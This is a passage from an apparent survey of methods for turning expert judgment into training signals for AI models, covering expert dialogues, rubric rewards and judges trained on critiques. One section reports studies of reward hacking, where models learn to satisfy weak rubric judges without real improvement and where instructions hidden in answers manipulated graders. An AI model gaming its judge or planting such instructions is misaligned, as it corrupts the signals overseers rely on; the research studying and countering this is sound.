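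The questioner also decides when to stop. An expert would stop soonest on the points that felt most obvious to her, where she is most likely to have skipped steps. But if the questioner goes on too long, the expert may start inventing reasons to satisfy them. Afterwards, someone transcribes the recording, removes the small talk and most of the questions, and keeps the hesitations and changes of mind. An hour of talk yields 10 to 20 records of reasoning.

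To test the method, Zou and Xu compared 20 such records with 20 that the same expert wrote alone, all about creative decisions in fiction. Three AI models scored each record from 1 to 5, with no label showing which kind it was.

| Quality | Dialogue | Expert alone |
|---|---|---|
| Natural reasoning, with hesitation and self-correction | 4.80 | 1.30 |
| Information per unit of length | 3.02 | 4.07 |
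| Completeness of the reasoning | 2.91 | 2.63 |
| Unstated premises made explicit | 2.85 | 2.88 |
| Exploration of "what if" alternatives | 1.50 | 1.20 |

Only the first two differences are statistically significant. The first is almost guaranteed, since people hesitate and correct themselves when they talk but delete such things when they write. The method is mainly meant to bring out unstated premises, but it made no difference on that measure. Zou and Xu suggest that the scoring instructions were poor, or that this expert was already good at explaining himself. The "what if" score was low even for the dialogues, although such questions are supposed to be the method's most powerful tool. The two researchers were the questioner and the expert, which makes it harder to know how the method would work for anyone else.

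In *Creative Quality Alignment*, Zou and Xu (2026) report that they first tried a tree of criteria, with six main dimensions that split into smaller ones. It failed because annotators often felt that a paragraph didn't work as a whole but couldn't assign the fault to any branch. So they used about 100 records from the dialogues to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The training took less than six minutes on one processor.

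The test had 20 pairs of options, each with a better and a worse choice for a decision in a story. For each pair, the researchers used the model's probabilities to calculate how strongly the story's context pointed to each option, then subtracted the worse option's figure from the better one's. The average gap grew from 14.37 to 23.94 after training. The improvement had a p-value of 0.041 and an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.50, meaning the average improvement was half the typical spread of improvements between pairs. The gap did not change significantly on 20 factual pairs.

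This is weaker evidence than the p-value suggests. The researchers tested seven saved versions of the model and chose which one to report by looking at the p-values and effect sizes on these same 20 pairs. Only two of the seven had a p-value below 0.05. The test was also one-sided, so it looked only for an improvement. The average change was positive in all seven versions, and the factual pairs never showed anything similar, which favours a real effect. But the researchers built the test themselves. They also didn't train a second model on records that the expert had written alone, so even if the training worked, the dialogues may not have contributed.

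Most importantly, nobody judged any writing by the trained model. Zou and Xu argue that such a test is unnecessary because a language model uses the same probabilities to assess text as to write it, so better judgment must bring better writing. Their own results make this hard to accept. After training, the model gave passages of published fiction a lower probability, and the drop was slightly larger than for factual texts. They attribute the drop to a general narrowing of the model's output. They may be right, but the same training still improved one measure of judgment and worsened another, and only people reading the model's writing could settle which measure matters for it.

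### Reacting to labelled cases

Experts can also correct a model's attempts. *CALICO* (Yuan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for researchers who sort large amounts of text into categories using a codebook, a written guide that defines each label. The system turns the codebook into a prompt, and a model labels some texts. The expert reviews the labels and comments in ordinary language, for example that the model keeps confusing two labels. The system condenses the comments into proposed guidance and shows how the prompt would change, and the expert accepts or rejects the revision.

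Correcting a wrong rule is easier than thinking up the right one. In the lawyer's case, the system might notice that she rejected three drafts and propose a rule that the deadline must be in the first paragraph. She could reply that this applies only when the client has less than a month left.

The experiment tested a different part of the system, which uses the expert's labels but not comments. A model labels examples that the expert has already labelled, looks for patterns in its mistakes, and writes rules to prevent them. The system drops new rules if accuracy falls on a separate set of the expert's labels. Two trained coders had each labelled about 330 messages that people sent to AI companions for how much and how intimately users disclosed about themselves. On messages not used in the tuning, the revised prompts raised average agreement with the first coder from 58.5% to 71.5%, and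 with the second from 56.1% to 63.5%.

The baseline already had the codebook, so the added rules supplied something the codebook left out. They were also specific to each coder. On intimacy, where the two coders agreed on only 34.8% of messages, a prompt tuned to the first coder matched that coder's labels 75.2% of the time and the second coder's only 41.0%. The developer therefore still has to choose whose standard the model should learn. The gains also varied. On whether a disclosure was a confession, agreement with the first coder rose by 29.4 points and agreement with the second by 0.5.

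These results help explain why stated criteria failed in the business study. Yuan and colleagues repeated the intimacy test with other models, including Qwen3-8B, which is about the size of the model that Lin and colleagues used. With written rules, Qwen3-8B's agreement with the first coder rose from 37.1% to 57.9%. This was well below the 73% to 78% that larger models reached, but it shows that a model of this size can use written rules. Model size is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason for the failure in the business study. The content of the criteria, or the attempt to insert them by editing, looks like a better explanation. The rules that worked were ordinary sentences, so at least some of what the coders had left unstated could be put into words once a model had their decisions to work from.

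### Comments or votes?

Yuan and colleagues didn't measure whether experts' comments improve the guidance, but a study at Microsoft compared comments with simple votes. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) recruited 411 finance professionals to help produce good reference answers for evaluating AI-written financial briefs. For each of 520 questions about companies, professionals picked the best of three AI drafts, then wrote what they liked about it and what would improve it, which produced 3,853 critiques.

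A model revised the drafts in two ways. The first revision followed a summary of the written critiques. For the second, the model saw only which draft had won, and had to infer why that draft was better and improve on it using its own knowledge of the field. Another 100 professionals then rated the winning drafts and both revisions for 50 questions, without knowing which version was which.

| Version | Average rating out of 10 |
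|---|---|
| Winning draft, unrevised | 6.87 |
| Revised using written critiques | 7.33 |
| Revised using votes only | 7.29 |

Both revisions beat the original by a statistically significant margin, but they did not differ significantly from each other. The experts' comments apparently added little to their votes. One reason may be that many comments were very short. Suggestions for improvement averaged 12 words, and almost a third were blank or no longer than five words.

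The comparison was also slightly unfair to the critiques, because the model was told to keep critique-based revisions within 20% of the original length. One of the best vote-based revisions cut a rambling answer from 1,643 words to 478, which the critique-based version was not allowed to do. But the study had no version in which a model revised the draft without expert input, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the experts and how much from a second pass by a capable model.

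Revision could also make answers worse. The weakest originals gained up to 4 points, while those rated 9 or 10 lost 2.2 points on average. Ling and colleagues blame unnecessary restructuring of answers that were already good. Some of this pattern would appear even if revision did nothing, because an answer rated unusually high partly by luck tends to score lower when rated again. Still, their advice to revise only weak answers is sensible. They validated the method only on questions where the first group had largely agreed on the best draft, so it may work less well where experts disagree.

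The method is quick. Each critique took less than five minutes, so with about seven people per question the total was around half an hour, compared with an estimated two to four hours for an expert to write an answer. But the professionals regularly read or wrote such briefs and may not have been specialists in the question's subject. Their most common requests were for better headings, tables and summaries, which a rater can ask for without checking the substance.

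### Dividing an expert's time

If the developer has ten hours of the tax lawyer's time, it should probably spend the first hour asking her what her standards are. The interviewed tutors' guide improved GPT-4o's replies. The lawyer can state that appeals have deadlines and that negotiation doesn't extend them, which a model might need hundreds of memos to infer, or might never infer. She should write her criteria while judging memos instead of months afterwards.

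Most of the other nine hours should go to cases. Her verdicts on actual drafts can reveal how much weight she gives each criterion and where she sets the threshold for accepting a draft. Stated criteria seem to fail most often on these two points. The system can turn her verdicts into proposed rules for her to correct. Probing takes a lot of time and has the weakest evidence behind it, so it makes sense to save it for surprises that give the questioner a specific gap to ask about, such as a draft that follows every rule but that she still rejects.

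The choice of cases matters as much as the choice of expert. In the business study, the average gain from a single example ranged from 2.5 to 8.0 points depending on which example the researchers used. If every draft the lawyer sees concerns a client with months left to appeal, she will have no reason to mention what she does when only nineteen days remain.

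## Expert rubrics as training rewards

The tax lawyer has now stated her standards, judged drafts and corrected the rules a model inferred from her verdicts. She can't score every memo that reinforcement learning requires, so a developer can write her standards into a rubric and have a model score the memos against it.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the basic method. Each prompt gets its own list of criteria, and each criterion has a weight. The judge gives an answer 1 for every criterion it meets and 0 for every one it doesn't. The reward is

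r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k·c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

where c_j is the verdict on criterion j and w_j is its weight. Dividing by the total weight puts long and short rubrics on the same scale. With a single criterion, that the answer must match a known one, the formula becomes the ordinary reward for a maths problem. In a second version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score from 1 to 10, so nobody has to choose exact weights.

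One medical prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but correcting the whole deficit quickly is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150. The rubric gives a weight of 5 each to applying the formula and recommending about 150, 4 to explaining why the first dose should be only partial, and less to showing the steps and using the patient's details.

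A model, rather than a doctor, wrote this rubric because human-written rubrics are scarce. The researchers used GPT-4o to write the medical rubrics and another OpenAI model, o3-mini, to write the science ones. Both models worked from reference answers in existing datasets.

### Do rubrics beat plain scores?

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For comparison, they trained the same model on scores from 1 to 10 that the judge gave without a rubric. They tested the models on HealthBench, which has 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by 262 physicians, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The best rubric-trained model beat the one trained without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms. These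 gains came from the second version, which uses one overall score instead of a weighted sum. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than criteria written for each prompt.

A smaller experiment, with 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing, separates the rubric from the reference answer.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
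| Fine-tuning on experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Plain score | 23.9% |
| Score by a judge that sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Adding either a reference answer or a rubric raised the score by about 8 points, and adding both raised it by 12. Rubrics written by physicians did no better than rubrics a model wrote from a good answer. In a field like this, experts' time may be better spent writing answers than writing rubrics.

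Human-written rubrics look more valuable in other tests. Chen and colleagues report in their survey that on RubricBench, a set of deliberately hard comparisons, replacing model-written rubrics with human ones raised judges' accuracy by an average of 27%. They also cite a test in which carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy to 42.9%, from 55.6% without a rubric.

Labelling criteria by importance did not improve results in a further comparison. A full rubric scored 37.2%, and the same rubric without the labels scored 38.8%. Removing the "pitfall" criteria, meant to catch common mistakes, made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models are bad at guessing which mistakes matter. Another possible reason appears in the bicarbonate rubric, whose pitfall criterion begins "Does not mention the risks". The weighted sum adds credit for every pitfall criterion met, on the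 assumption that each describes good behaviour. A doctor would probably have quickly noticed that, with this wording, a literal judge would reward an answer for leaving out the risks.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the final test. A model that had learned to please GPT-4o-mini without giving better medical advice would have scored well too.

### When one criterion depends on another

Suppose the tax lawyer's rubric has four criteria, and the judge scores each from 0 to 2. Dividing each score by 2 puts it on the same scale as before. The judge then scores three memos.

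| Criterion | Weight | Clumsy memo | Smooth memo | Bare memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct filing deadline | 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Explains the disputed rule | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Weighs negotiation against an appeal | 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Reads clearly | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Reward** | | **0.75** | **0.60** | **0.50** |

The clumsy memo scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.75. The smooth memo scores only 0.15 less, although it omits the deadline and the client could lose its appeal as a result. The gap is small because, in a weighted sum, enough small merits can offset a fatal fault.

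If the group contained only the first two memos, the small gap between their scores would do no harm, because GRPO's advantages would be +1 and −1 however small the gap was. The problem arises when the group also includes the bare memo, which contains the deadline and little else. The weighted sum ranks it below the smooth memo, which omits the deadline. The advantages are then +1.30 for the first memo, −0.16 for the smooth one and −1.14 for the bare one, so training discourages the bare memo far more than the smooth one.

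Giving essential criteria a veto corrects the ranking. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) set the whole reward to zero if an answer scores below half on any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more essential criteria. If the deadline is the only essential criterion, the smooth memo's reward drops to 0 and the other two rewards stay the same. The advantages become +1.07 for the clumsy memo, +0.27 for the bare one and −1.34 for the smooth one.

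But if every draft in a group omits the deadline, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A veto also makes the judge's mistakes more serious, since one wrong verdict on the deadline gives a good memo a reward of zero.

A milder approach starts from the way criteria depend on one another. Advice about negotiating is worth little to a client who is about to miss the deadline, yet a weighted sum pays for it in full. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, have a model map such dependencies before training, then discount the credit for a criterion when the one it depends on fails. They multiply the credit by

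q + (1 − q)·λ

where q is the estimated probability that the answer meets the supporting criterion, and λ is the share of credit that survives if it doesn't. They set λ to 0.6 for a weak dependency, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when a criterion applies only if the other holds. If weighing the options depends strongly on the deadline, the smooth memo keeps a fifth of its 0.2 for that criterion. Its reward falls to 0.44, just below the bare memo's 0.50. It still earns full credit for explaining the rule, which is useful with or without the date.

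Qwen2.5-7B scored an average of 66.4 when trained with a weighted sum, 64.0 with a hard gate on every dependency, and 72.6 with the soft discount. The tests covered medical conversations, general writing and the legal tasks in PLawBench. The hard gate did worse than the weighted sum, which ignores the dependencies. In cases that people had checked, the hard gate kept only 23% of the credit that dependent criteria deserved, compared with 65% for the soft discount. A veto on the filing deadline could still work, because checking one date gives the judge far fewer chances to make a mistake than applying a gate to every dependency.

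Developers can get much of the benefit by rewording the rubric. When the researchers wrote each dependency into the criterion and kept the ordinary weighted sum, the average for the two models they tested rose from 66.5 to 70.2. The soft discount raised it to 73.3. For the memo, the third criterion would become "weighs negotiation against an appeal, given the filing deadline".

The method cannot represent alternatives, such as one law partner's preference for a flat instruction and the other's for balanced options. The people who compared the trained models' answers judged them on how well they fit the rubric, not on whether a specialist would find them correct.

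### From a hundred judgments to a reward

A veto makes the reward more like a yes-or-no verdict, which gives GRPO less to learn from. If each output succeeds with probability p, a group of G outputs will all succeed or all fail with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard argue for graded rewards when training a model to rewrite users' questions before a search. With pass-or-fail rewards, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward. If each attempt has a 0.1 chance of success, this happens in 43% of groups of eight. On difficult prompts, every attempt fails in most of these groups.

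The researchers turn a small amount of expert judgment into a reward in four steps. First, experts grade about 100 rewrites, chosen to include good and bad ones. They score each 0, 1 or 2 for whether the search found the answer, and give similar scores on four criteria that help explain why. Second, the researchers turn these explanations into instructions for a model judge. Keeping the user's meaning has a weight of 0.35, keeping names and other key details 0.25, being specific 0.25, and being well formed 0.15. Third, they check that the judge ranks rewrites as the experts did. Finally, they train the rewriting model on a blend of the rubric score and a graded measure of how well the search worked.

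The test measured how often a passage with the answer appeared among the top three search results.

| Reward | Groups with usable variation | Answer in top three |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | – | 71.9% |
| Yes or no | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Graded search results | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded search results and rubric | about 44% | 73.6–74.0% |

The paper's headline gains are up to 6 percentage points in this measure and 6.7 in a related one that gives more credit when the answer ranks higher. Both are gains over the yes-or-no reward, a weak baseline that did worse than not rewriting the question. The gain over no rewriting was only about 2 points. The comparison with the yes-or-no reward also involved a second change, because in the graded runs but not the yes-or-no run, the training software replaced groups that had no variation.

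The last two rows of the table are the fairest test of the rubric. Adding it raised accuracy by about 2 points, though it increased usable variation by only about 3 points because the graded search results had already supplied most of it. The rubric made the existing variation more useful for training. Two judges not used in training also rated the rubric-trained models' final answers slightly higher, which is some evidence that the models hadn't simply learned to score well with the training judge.

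The study used general questions rather than financial work. They came from Natural Questions, a public set with known answers, and the search part of the reward checked whether passages contained those answers. A financial firm would often have no such answers to check against. The four criteria were also general, and the researchers say they would replace them in an expert field. They give no figure for how closely the judge agreed with the experts. The study provides good evidence for graded rewards but little evidence on whether 100 expert judgments are enough to train a model for expert work.

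### Satisfying the judge instead of the expert

A rubric reward is still a proxy that a model can over-optimise. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of the damage comes from judges that misapply the rubric. They trained models on medical and science prompts with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly credited and calculated what share, by weight, a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected.

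| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Late in training, most of the new credit the weaker judge gave was for things that the whole panel agreed the answers didn't do. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with this judge improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving. Gunjal and colleagues also used the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, for both training and testing, so their models probably improved, but perhaps by less than they reported.

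The judges made three types of error, about equally often. Suppose the tax lawyer's rubric requires a memo to state the deadline and explain that negotiating doesn't extend it. A judge may give full credit to a memo that only states the deadline. It may infer a deadline from "act promptly". Or it may accept a general paragraph about deadlines in place of this client's date. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many errors, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria should prevent some errors of the first type.

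Yu and colleagues use a program instead of the judge for simple checks. A model extracts a value from the answer without knowing the correct one, and the program compares the two. For the memo, the model would copy out the filing date and the program would check it against the assessment letter. The researchers tested this on answers designed to fool the judge, in tasks that involved images. The system wrongly gave credit 18.0% of the time, compared with 21.2% without the program and 22.4% when the model could see the correct values. On ordinary answers, accuracy was about 95% in all three cases, so testing only on those would have missed the difference.

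Training rewards answers that exploit such weaknesses. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise, and defines gaming as training that raises the bias, for instance by exploiting a judge's preference for long answers. Students can also use the cruder method of hiding instructions in an answer. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, such instructions manipulated rubric-based graders in 56.9% of attempts on average.

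Another remedy is to randomly remove some criteria from the reward at each step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes 30 to 50% of them, the same ones for every answer in a group. A trick that satisfies one criterion then isn't rewarded every time. Near-duplicate criteria can defeat this. If three criteria all reward tidy formatting and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. The researchers therefore also tried removing similar criteria as a block.

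The tests used a training judge and a stronger judge that played no part in training. Without dropout, the training judge's score for the medical model climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. In science, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. It raised the late-training average in science from 50.4% to 57.4%, and its largest gain in medicine was 3 points.

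Stopping training early looks more effective than dropout. Without dropout, the science model peaked at 67.5%, ten points above the late average with dropout. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much per token, but a developer needs it only for occasional checks. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers while it can see the rubric, and the developer measures how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference in likelihood shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In their runs, it stopped shrinking at about the time real improvement stopped.

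Dropout also has a drawback for a rubric like the lawyer's. The method always keeps at least three criteria, so it would remove one of her four at a time. On a quarter of the steps it would remove the deadline criterion, and the smooth memo would then beat the clumsy one by 1.00 to 0.58. A developer would probably want to exempt essential criteria from dropout. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faults in the rubric before training starts, which would complement these measures.

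### Qualities that nobody listed

Even a perfect judge can't reward a quality that is missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with the stronger judge to the untrained model's answers. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

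The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including particular content, and less than 9% penalised faults. Listing what a tax memo should include is much easier than listing every way it could be misleading, padded or beside the point. The model learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. These rubrics were model-written, but the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench have a similar imbalance, with 76% of the weight on content that should be present. A rising HealthBench score can therefore hide the same decline. The researchers didn't test whether more penalties would have prevented the decline, and no doctor compared the answers.

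In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model produce work for 30 legal tasks at three quality levels by asking for more or less depth, precision and nuance. Then 51 practising lawyers either scored the work with rubrics written by legal experts or chose the better of two pieces. For each task, the researchers measured how well the lawyers' verdicts reproduced the intended order. The average rank correlation, where 1 is perfect, was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores. Comparisons also took less than half as long as rubric scoring.

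Those correlations exaggerate the difference, because each is based on a ranking of only three levels, so a single swap changes it a lot. In individual judgments, the lawyers favoured the higher-quality work 67% of the time with comparisons and 54% of the time with rubrics, where chance is 50%. The better work also tended to be longer, and the researchers estimate that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. The median comparison took under two minutes, which is hardly enough time to read two legal documents and too little to also check details such as dates.

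The rubrics may also have been poorly suited to the test. On about three-quarters of the criterion-level comparisons, work from two different levels received the same score. *SoK* points out that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers, and that the three levels differed in every quality. Real legal answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are good at catching omissions such as a memo that leaves out the filing deadline. The study is therefore better evidence that rubrics miss depth and nuance than that they miss serious omissions.

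Chen and colleagues' survey cites a proof that for any fixed, finite list of criteria, some true standard of quality has no correlation with the list. The proof doesn't show that the tax lawyer's standard is one of these, and writing a new rubric for each prompt avoids using a fixed list. The survey also describes a more practical limit, that rubrics are better at separating bad answers from acceptable ones than good answers from excellent ones. Once every memo has the deadline, a clear explanation and sensible advice, the partner's best work scores no higher on the four criteria than a competent associate's.

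Adding penalties for padding and errors to a rubric can make grading less accurate. When GPT-5.4 applied the *JudgmentBench* rubrics, its deductions cancelled out the extra points that better work had earned, and removing them made its rankings much more accurate. Another approach is to count only errors, since mistakes may be easier to list than all the ways work can be good. Developers can also revise the rubric during training as new faults appear.

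A model can also use the rubric to compare answers instead of scoring each one. *SoK* reports that on American law exams, this worked as well as ordinary rubric grading. For the memos, a developer could keep a veto for the deadline and use comparisons for everything else, though none of these studies trained a model that way.

It could also reserve some of the lawyer's time for checking the reward. If she compared two pairs of memos, each with one old and one new, every 20 steps of a 600-step run, she would make 60 comparisons. At fifteen minutes each, these would take 15 hours and cost about $2,100 at $141 an hour. Sixty comparisons wouldn't detect a small decline, but they would probably reveal one as large as the panel found.

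## Written expert feedback collected during training

The tax lawyer finished her rubric before training began, so it can't cover mistakes that the model starts making later. She could also read some of its memos during training and write down what is wrong with them. Ye and Benton tested a way of turning such comments into a better reward as training goes on:

1. Train the model against a proxy reward, in this case the score from a cheap model judge.
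2. Have the expert score a sample of the latest outputs from time to time, and stop when her scores fall.
3. Collect her written feedback on fresh outputs.
4. Update the judge with that feedback and resume training.

Suppose the first judge gives credit for any date. After a few hundred steps the memos are full of dates, and the scores the lawyer gives them start to fall because of over-optimisation. She writes that one memo gives the date of a meeting but not the filing deadline. The updated judge checks for the filing deadline, and training continues.

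Stopping in time matters because Ye and Benton found the damage hard to reverse. In one version of the method, the expert checked 100 outputs every 50 steps. In another, the judges stayed reliable for longer, so Ye and Benton updated them on a fixed schedule, every 250 to 800 steps.

### Short stories and research plans

They tried the method on two tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote 1,000-word short stories on suggested topics. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, read proposals for research on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. The plan had to be detailed enough for someone to follow exactly and take about a week to carry out. In both tasks, the judge started as a copy of the model being trained. A stronger model stood in for the expert, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus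 4.5 for the plans. It wrote a long critique of each output, then scored it out of 100.

To find out how much training could achieve, the researchers first trained each model directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 reviews and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then measured the share of that gain that a cheaper method achieves, which they call the performance gap recovered:

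PGR = (score with the method − starting score) / (score with direct training − starting score)

A PGR of 100% means matching direct training, which the researchers cut off by hand because the outputs eventually became repetitive.

| Judge | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Updated through its prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer reviews | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
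| Fine-tuned on less feedback | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on more feedback | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

To update the prompt, Opus read ten outputs with its own grades and the judge's, then wrote a rubric to bring the judge's grades closer to its own. The researchers generated 10 or 20 rubrics this way and averaged the scores from the three that agreed best with the expert. This was a large improvement on the original judge for stories but no improvement for plans, where the judge recovered 39% without any update. The researchers suggest that more capable models may benefit less from explicit grading guidance. Even for stories, later rubrics added little after the first update. Choosing the outputs on which the judge and the expert disagreed most didn't help either.

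Fine-tuning worked much better. It trained the judge to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores. The smallest version started with 3,000 reviews and added 1,500 at each update, while the largest version for stories started with 20,000 and added 10,000. The method can't start with just a few reviews, because fine-tuning on a small number made the story judge agree less with the expert than before.

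The researchers also tested whether the later updates mattered by restarting training from the original Qwen3-8B with judges saved from different rounds. Judges from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, but the first-round judge, which had learned only from the original model's stories, did not. The later judges had learned from more reviews as well as fresher ones, so this test can't fully separate the effects of quantity and freshness. But all the judges agreed with the expert about equally well on stories like the original model's, and the later judges' advantage appeared only after several hundred steps of training, as one would expect if fresh feedback was what helped. All these results come from only one or two runs per method.

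### Predicting whether a judge will help

A developer would like to know whether a judge is good enough before training on its scores. Ye and Benton derive a rough test. Training makes each output more or less likely in proportion to its advantage according to the judge, so the change in the expert's average score is approximately

Δ ≈ η × average of (A_judge × R_expert)

where A_judge is the output's advantage, R_expert is the expert's score and η is a small positive number that depends on the training settings. For the four memo drafts from earlier, the lay rater's scores gave advantages of +0.58 for each of the three smooth drafts and −1.73 for the one with the deadline. The lawyer scored them 3, 3, 3 and 9. The average product is about −2.6, so training on the lay rater's scores would lower the lawyer's average.

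In practice, the formula often predicted an improvement when the expert's scores were falling, possibly because some failures, such as incoherent or very long outputs, appear suddenly. A related measure, the correlation between the judge's advantages and the expert's, helped rank similar judges. But measuring it cleanly took about 1,000 expert reviews, and it can't replace regular checks.

### Why scores without reasons failed sooner

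One version of the story judge learned only from the expert's scores. It had as much data as the largest fine-tuned version, but over-optimisation began within 200 steps of every update. The judge that also learned from the critiques could train the model for 800 steps between updates.

If a lawyer gives a memo only a score of 3 out of 10, the AI judge has to infer the reason, as it would from a click. Each update corrects the judge's latest wrong inference, but the judge then makes another. If the lawyer also writes that the memo omits the filing date, the judge has less to infer.

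The scores turned out to be unnecessary. In another version, the judge read the expert's critique without the score and wrote its own grading. The researchers removed gradings that mentioned the critique, then trained the judge to produce the remaining ones without seeing the critique. For stories, this recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as training on the same amount of data with both critiques and scores. The lawyer could therefore explain what is wrong with a memo without deciding whether to score it 61 or 64.

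The score-only judge produced a number directly, though, while the others wrote out their reasoning first, so some of their advantage may have come from reasoning before scoring. A fairer test would compare two judges that both write critiques, only one of which has learned from the expert's reasons.

Two studies come close to this, and both use critiques written by people. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained judges that write a critique of two answers and then pick the better one. Developers usually reward such a judge for picking the right answer, but with only two options it can easily be right for a bad reason. When the models picked the right answer, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's critiques and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's missed the main points that human critics had made, though a critique that made a different but valid point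 would also count as a miss. The researchers therefore gave an extra reward when the judge picked correctly and its critique matched the human one.

The human critiques came from *HelpSteer3* (2025), a dataset with written feedback from more than 7,000 annotators. Rewarding judges for matching these critiques improved their scores on all seven test sets. Wang and colleagues report an average of 64.8%, compared with 61.6% for judges trained on picks alone. However, the seven scores behind the higher figure average 63.4%, so the gain is about 1.9 points instead of 3.2. In comparisons evaluated by four AI models, a chatbot trained with the critique-trained judge won 52% and lost 39% against one trained with the picks-only judge.

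Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, argue that a single number for how well two critiques match wastes most of what the human wrote. Their system learns from human critiques to list the points that a good critique should cover. It then marks each point as matched, missing or misstated in the judge's critique, and combines the counts into a score:

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Here m is the number of matched points, u the number missing and e the number misstated. Suppose a good critique of the smooth memo would say that it explains the rule clearly, omits the deadline and wrongly implies that negotiation is safe. If the judge's critique praises the explanation, ignores the deadline and says the advice to negotiate is sound, it scores 2 / (2 + 1 + 2) = 0.4. When all of a judge's attempts pick the wrong answer, the system also uses the marked list as hints for another attempt.

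| Training signal | Qwen3-4B judge | Gemma3-12B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right pick only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Match with human critiques, as one number | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| Separate points from human critiques | 69.2% | 70.3% |

These are averages over seven test sets. The middle row is the method of Wang and colleagues, which added almost nothing here. Written reasons seem to help, even when every judge writes critiques, but the benefit depends on keeping the separate points instead of compressing them into one number. Only 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs had human critiques, so the judges could apply what they learned from those pairs to the rest.

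Both studies used a fixed set of critiques, mostly of other models' answers to general, scientific and coding questions. They provide little evidence about expert feedback on the trained model's own latest work. However, Wang and colleagues found that the model they used to score critiques became less accurate during training unless they kept updating it.

Developers can also train the model directly on feedback, without a judge. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) let a model revise its answer after reading feedback, then trained it to write an answer like the revised one on its first attempt. Given the lawyer's comment about the deadline, the model would correct its memo and learn from the corrected version. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models trained to act on critiques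 may also learn to follow wrong ones.

### What the reviews would cost

Ye and Benton count reviews rather than hours because their expert was a model. A human expert might need fifteen minutes per review, about five to read 1,000 words and ten to write a useful critique. Shorter comments can take much less time. Annotators for *Help Me Write a Story* (2025) spent a median of 82 seconds on each example, and their comments averaged about ten words. Checking facts takes longer. Crowd workers in a Google DeepMind study, described below, checked about 25 individual sentences an hour.

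The table uses the story task and the $141 hourly rate given earlier. The first row is based on the researchers' statement that about 3,000 reviews was roughly 50 times fewer than direct training used.

| Method | Reviews | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training on the expert's scores | 150,000 | 37,500 | $5.3 million |
| Fine-tuned judge, 100% of the gap | 50,000 | 12,500 | $1.8 million |
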